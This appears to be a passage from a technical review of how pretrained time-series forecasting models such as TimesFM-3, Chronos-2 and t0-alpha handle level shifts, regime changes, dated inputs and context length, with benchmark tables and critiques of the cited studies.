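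Each version of the transformer came close to the best possible method for the information it was given. This was also true in sequences of 40 where each value depended on the previous one. In another test, where the new coefficients were roughly the old ones with the opposite sign, the transformer given the exact date matched a method that uses the old data to predict the new regime. The theory does not cover this result. Using old data this way would also help after maintenance resets.

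These networks trained on the same kind of sequence they were tested on. A pretrained forecaster trains on a mixture of real and artificial series, few of which may contain breaks like the user's.

### Giving the date to a pretrained model

Dudley and colleagues also tried the idea on Thai infectious-disease data from 1980 to 2021, using TabPFN, a network pretrained on tables. They turned each policy change into a 30-step episode with one table row per step. Each row held the time, the normalised value and whether the change was expected to raise or lower the series. To forecast one episode, the model also received the other episodes as context, including those for other diseases. Some versions added a column encoding the distance to the policy change.

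The extra column cut the mean absolute error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, but the advantage faded once readings from the new regime arrived. Each forecast covered three steps and the change came at step 12, so only the forecasts from steps 10, 11 and 12 spanned it. The gain would be much smaller if averaged over the whole episode. The version without the extra column already included the direction of the shift, so the 25% reduction came from adding the date alone.

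The shredder's operators could use the same layout, with earlier filter cycles as the context and the distance column calculated from the booked date of the next replacement.

A second experiment tested next-day forecasts of the US federal funds rate and the S&P 500 index. The extra column gave the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. For both series, the error was lowest with this column and highest without any date information. The committee has only about eight scheduled meetings a year, so the average error over all days is a poor measure of accuracy around announcements. If the data include the emergency announcements of March 2020, the column also revealed their dates in advance, which no forecaster knew at the time.

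Meyer and colleagues tested t0-alpha with and without inputs whose future values are known at forecast time. On 30 tasks, these inputs raised the model's improvement over a seasonal naive forecast from 36.7% to 43.0%. For sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain, knowing the planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the error by 43%. But on 11 of the 30 tasks, the extra inputs made the forecasts worse, by up to 15%.

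On German electricity prices, shifting the input forecasts of demand and renewable generation by 16 hours roughly doubled the error. Maintenance bookings used as inputs could cause a similar loss of accuracy if the work is delayed.

Early warnings from past data are harder for these models to use. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three pretrained models a second series that was an exact copy of the target shifted 48 steps earlier, so it already contained every value to be forecast. On random walks, the error of Chronos-2, the 2025 successor to Chronos, fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value. When the copy was not shifted and its future values were given as input, Chronos-2 forecast almost perfectly. It is therefore safer to convert a reliable sign of a coming break into a dated input for the forecast period,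 because the model may not work out the delay itself.

### TimesFM-3 after a jump of ten noise standard deviations

Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on 7,200 simulated series, including 800 with a break. In these, the level wanders slightly, then jumps by ten noise standard deviations 70% of the way through the context. The model received only the raw readings and forecast the next 12 steps. The comparison methods included AutoETS (the automatic exponential smoothing method from the SynForecast test) and AutoARIMA (which chooses a linear model of past values and errors).

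The table shows the MASE. The jump inflates its denominator more in short series, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Context length | Readings since the break | Last value repeated | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | about 7 | 0.801 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| 48 | about 14 | 0.947 | 0.869 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| 96 | about 29 | 1.006 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.865 |
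| 200 | about 60 | 0.934 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.844 |

TimesFM-3 beat every classical method at lengths 48 and 96, but not at 24 or 200. Its margin over the next best method at 48 and 96 was 4% to 5%. Ebrahim and colleagues estimate that their design can miss differences below about 6%, so the result against AutoETS is close to a tie.

The test was also fairly easy for point forecasts. Between breaks, the best forecast for this process is an exponential average that gives the newest reading a weight of 0.22. Even with no adjustment for the jump, this average has only 3% of its weight on the old level after 14 readings. Only the shortest series tests quick recovery, and on it TimesFM-3 did slightly worse than repeating the last value.

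The prediction intervals differed much more. The 80% intervals of the classical methods contained 97% to 100% of outcomes, while those of TimesFM-3 contained 83% to 89% and were about half as wide. TimesFM-3 also had the best interval score, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses, at every length. Two other pretrained models had coverage in between, at 91% for TimesFM-2.5 and 92% for Chronos-Bolt.

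Classical intervals widen because they use one error variance for the whole history, including the jump. The jump raises the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes by 76% in a series of 24 readings but only about 12% in a series of 200, so something else must also widen the intervals. When the forecast repeats the last value, the interval is calculated as if the series were a random walk, which would make it about three times too wide at 12 steps even without the jump. Without matching series that have no break, we can't tell how much of the excess coverage comes from the break.

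Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the test with jumps of 3 to 15 noise standard deviations, in either direction and at varying positions. TimesFM-3's error relative to AutoARIMA's fell by about 3% with each doubling of the context length, and it fell slightly when the break came later. It also seemed to fall with larger jumps, but that could be chance.

TimesFM-3 predicts no percentiles below the 10th or above the 90th, so an operator who wants a 95% upper limit has to estimate it another way. Google's licence also does not allow commercial use of the released weights.

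On 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, TimesFM-3 had an average MASE of 0.607, against 0.540 for AutoARIMA, although the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised its average. For example, after the cuts in short-term interest rates in 2024, TimesFM-3 forecast a much larger further fall than occurred, because it extrapolated a policy-driven change in level as a trend.

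### Shortening the context

If old readings make a pretrained model's forecasts worse, the user can leave them out. Meyer and colleagues tested this on 12 forecasting tasks by limiting t0-alpha to the most recent readings, from 64 up to 8,192. For COVID-19 deaths, using the last 64 readings gave a 22% lower error than using the full history of 182. The researchers attribute this to the early months of the pandemic, which they say hurt the forecasts more than they helped.

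On three other tasks, a shorter context lowered the error by only 1% to 2%. On the rest, it left the error unchanged or raised it. With 64 readings, the error rose by 42% on hourly series, because 64 hours cover less than three daily cycles, and by 3.7% on daily or slower series. On average, the model needed a limit of 1,024 readings to come within 5% of its best accuracy.

Another experiment shows that the recent readings were the valuable ones in the COVID-19 series. When Meyer and colleagues hid a random three quarters of the history, leaving about 45 scattered readings, the error rose to 6.5 times its usual level. In contrast, 64 consecutive recent readings gave a lower error than the full history.

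The 22% gain comes from a single pandemic, and Meyer and colleagues measured it after the outcomes were available, whereas a user has to choose the context length beforehand. Pesaran and Timmermann's cross-validation takes little compute with a pretrained model, because trying several lengths on recent data requires only one forecast per length and no retraining. Averaging the forecasts from several lengths would be just as easy, though Meyer and colleagues did not test it.

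If the user knows the date of a level shift, they can also keep the full history, including its daily cycles, by moving the old readings to the new level. The same adjustment would let Loki handle a filter replacement.

### Regimes that change on a schedule

A series may also contain several breaks that follow a pattern, which a good forecaster should continue. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on a series that alternately rises and falls by 1 per step, switching direction at fixed intervals. The models read 200 steps and forecast the next 200. The table shows whether the forecasts continued the pattern.

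| Steps between switches | Switches in the context | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 19 | yes | yes |
| 25 | 7 | yes | no |
| 50 | 3 | no | no |
| 75 | 2 | no | no |
| 100 | 1 | no | no |

With 100 steps between switches, the context contains one rise and one fall, and nothing in it shows that the next switch is due, so the models could hardly have predicted it. The failures at 25 and 50 steps are more serious, because a seasonal naive forecast with the right period would continue those series almost exactly.

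Jander and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models failed because the regimes were long or because the context contained few switches. In their sine-wave test, both models continued a wave with a wavelength of 100 steps, which completes only two cycles in the context. The series that switches every 50 steps has the same period but sharp corners, so too few cycles can't be the whole explanation.

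Another of their series, which resembles a clogging filter, climbs by a small amount at each step and drops to zero when it passes a threshold. For thresholds of 5 and 10, both models forecast about the right peak before each drop. TimesFM-2.5 began to smooth the pattern at a threshold of 25 and lost it at 50, while Chronos-2 kept it better.

The results for high thresholds are hard to interpret. With the published step sizes, the series would rise about 0.24 per step and reach only 48 after 200 steps, so a threshold of 50 or more would never trigger a drop in the context. But the paper reports peaks near 75 and 100, so the actual settings must have differed. At a threshold of 10, the published settings give about four drops in the context, all at the same height. The shredder's replacements come at irregular intervals and at varying readings, which is a harder pattern to continue.

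Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 simple patterns, including a staircase, a series that moves in steps. They do not list the staircase among the models' blind spots. Chronos-2 still performed well on staircases after they fine-tuned it on simple trends. A regular staircase tests whether a model can continue steps that have already occurred several times, so good results on it are little evidence of how the model would handle a single unexpected jump.

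They do report one blind spot that could matter after such a jump. On trends and cycles, the models' forecasts fell between the historical average and the true value too often. This happened 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai, where 50% is ideal. Just after a break, the historical average mostly reflects the old level, so a similar pull would drag forecasts back towards that level. TimesFM-3 was not in this test, and its point errors after the simulated jump show no sign of a strong pull.

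### Possible explanations

The models may differ because of their synthetic training data. Ebrahim and colleagues note that the kind of synthetic data used to pretrain such models includes level shifts, which could have prepared TimesFM-3 for the simulated jump. Among series of similar difficulty, they found that TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA was 4% to 6% larger on breaks, saturating growth and intermittent demand than on standard linear series. But AutoARIMA's assumptions are also wrong for those three types, which would produce the same gap.

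Jander and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 failed on regime switches because their training data contained mostly trends and cycles. But they also report that the synthetic data for TimesFM included piecewise linear trends. Their switching series is itself piecewise linear, yet TimesFM-2.5 failed earlier than Chronos-2, which partly contradicts their explanation.

Normalisation is another possible cause of errors after a break. TimesFM-3 uses a version of RevIN. t0-alpha rescales readings by the mean and standard deviation of the context so far, then applies an inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values. Suppose t0-alpha receives a context of 8,192 readings with a level of 100 and a noise standard deviation of 2, and the last 24 readings have jumped to 120. The new readings enter the network at about 2.9, with their noise scaled to about a tenth of the old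 regime's. An output error of 0.05 then becomes a forecast error of 1.0 in the data's units, compared with 0.1 in a series without a break. If the user passes in only the last 24 readings, the error is 0.1 again.

Shortening the context therefore removes the old readings from both attention and the scaling, so the COVID-19 result can't show which change caused the gain.

Jander and colleagues also report that both models overestimate how persistent a series is, but they measured persistence by the autocorrelation of the forecast itself, and a correct forecast can be smooth even when the series is not. For example, if each value is 0.3 times the previous one plus noise, the best forecast is almost flat after three steps. The result therefore doesn't show a bias that would explain slow reactions to a break.

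Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence about causes than tests on a fixed model. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 on series with a leading copy of the target, its error fell by 17% to 24%, depending on the measure. This shows that the architecture can use such a copy, so its earlier failure to do so probably came from training. Fine-tuning on all their patterns together produced only small overall gains, which they took as a sign of limited capacity, though longer fine-tuning might have changed that result.

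Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, built a test that measures how forecasts respond to a change in a series. They start from real benchmark windows, strengthen one of eight features, and compare the change in the forecast with the change in the true values:

$$\text{NRMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_r (\Delta\hat y_r - \Delta y_r)^2}{\sum_r (\Delta y_r)^2}}$$

A perfect response scores 0, and a forecast that doesn't change scores 1. If a stronger shift raises the true values by 20 and the forecast by 15, the score is 0.25. One of the eight features is how regimes evolve over time. The score distinguishes a model that follows a break from one that only forecasts calm stretches well, but it can't show which part of the model is responsible.

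Developers could find that out by training the same model twice, once with level shifts in the synthetic data and once without. They could then compare the two on pairs of series that differ only in a break, as Sprangers and colleagues did with smaller models. This would take little compute by the standards of large models, since t0-alpha trained in 28 hours on four graphics cards.
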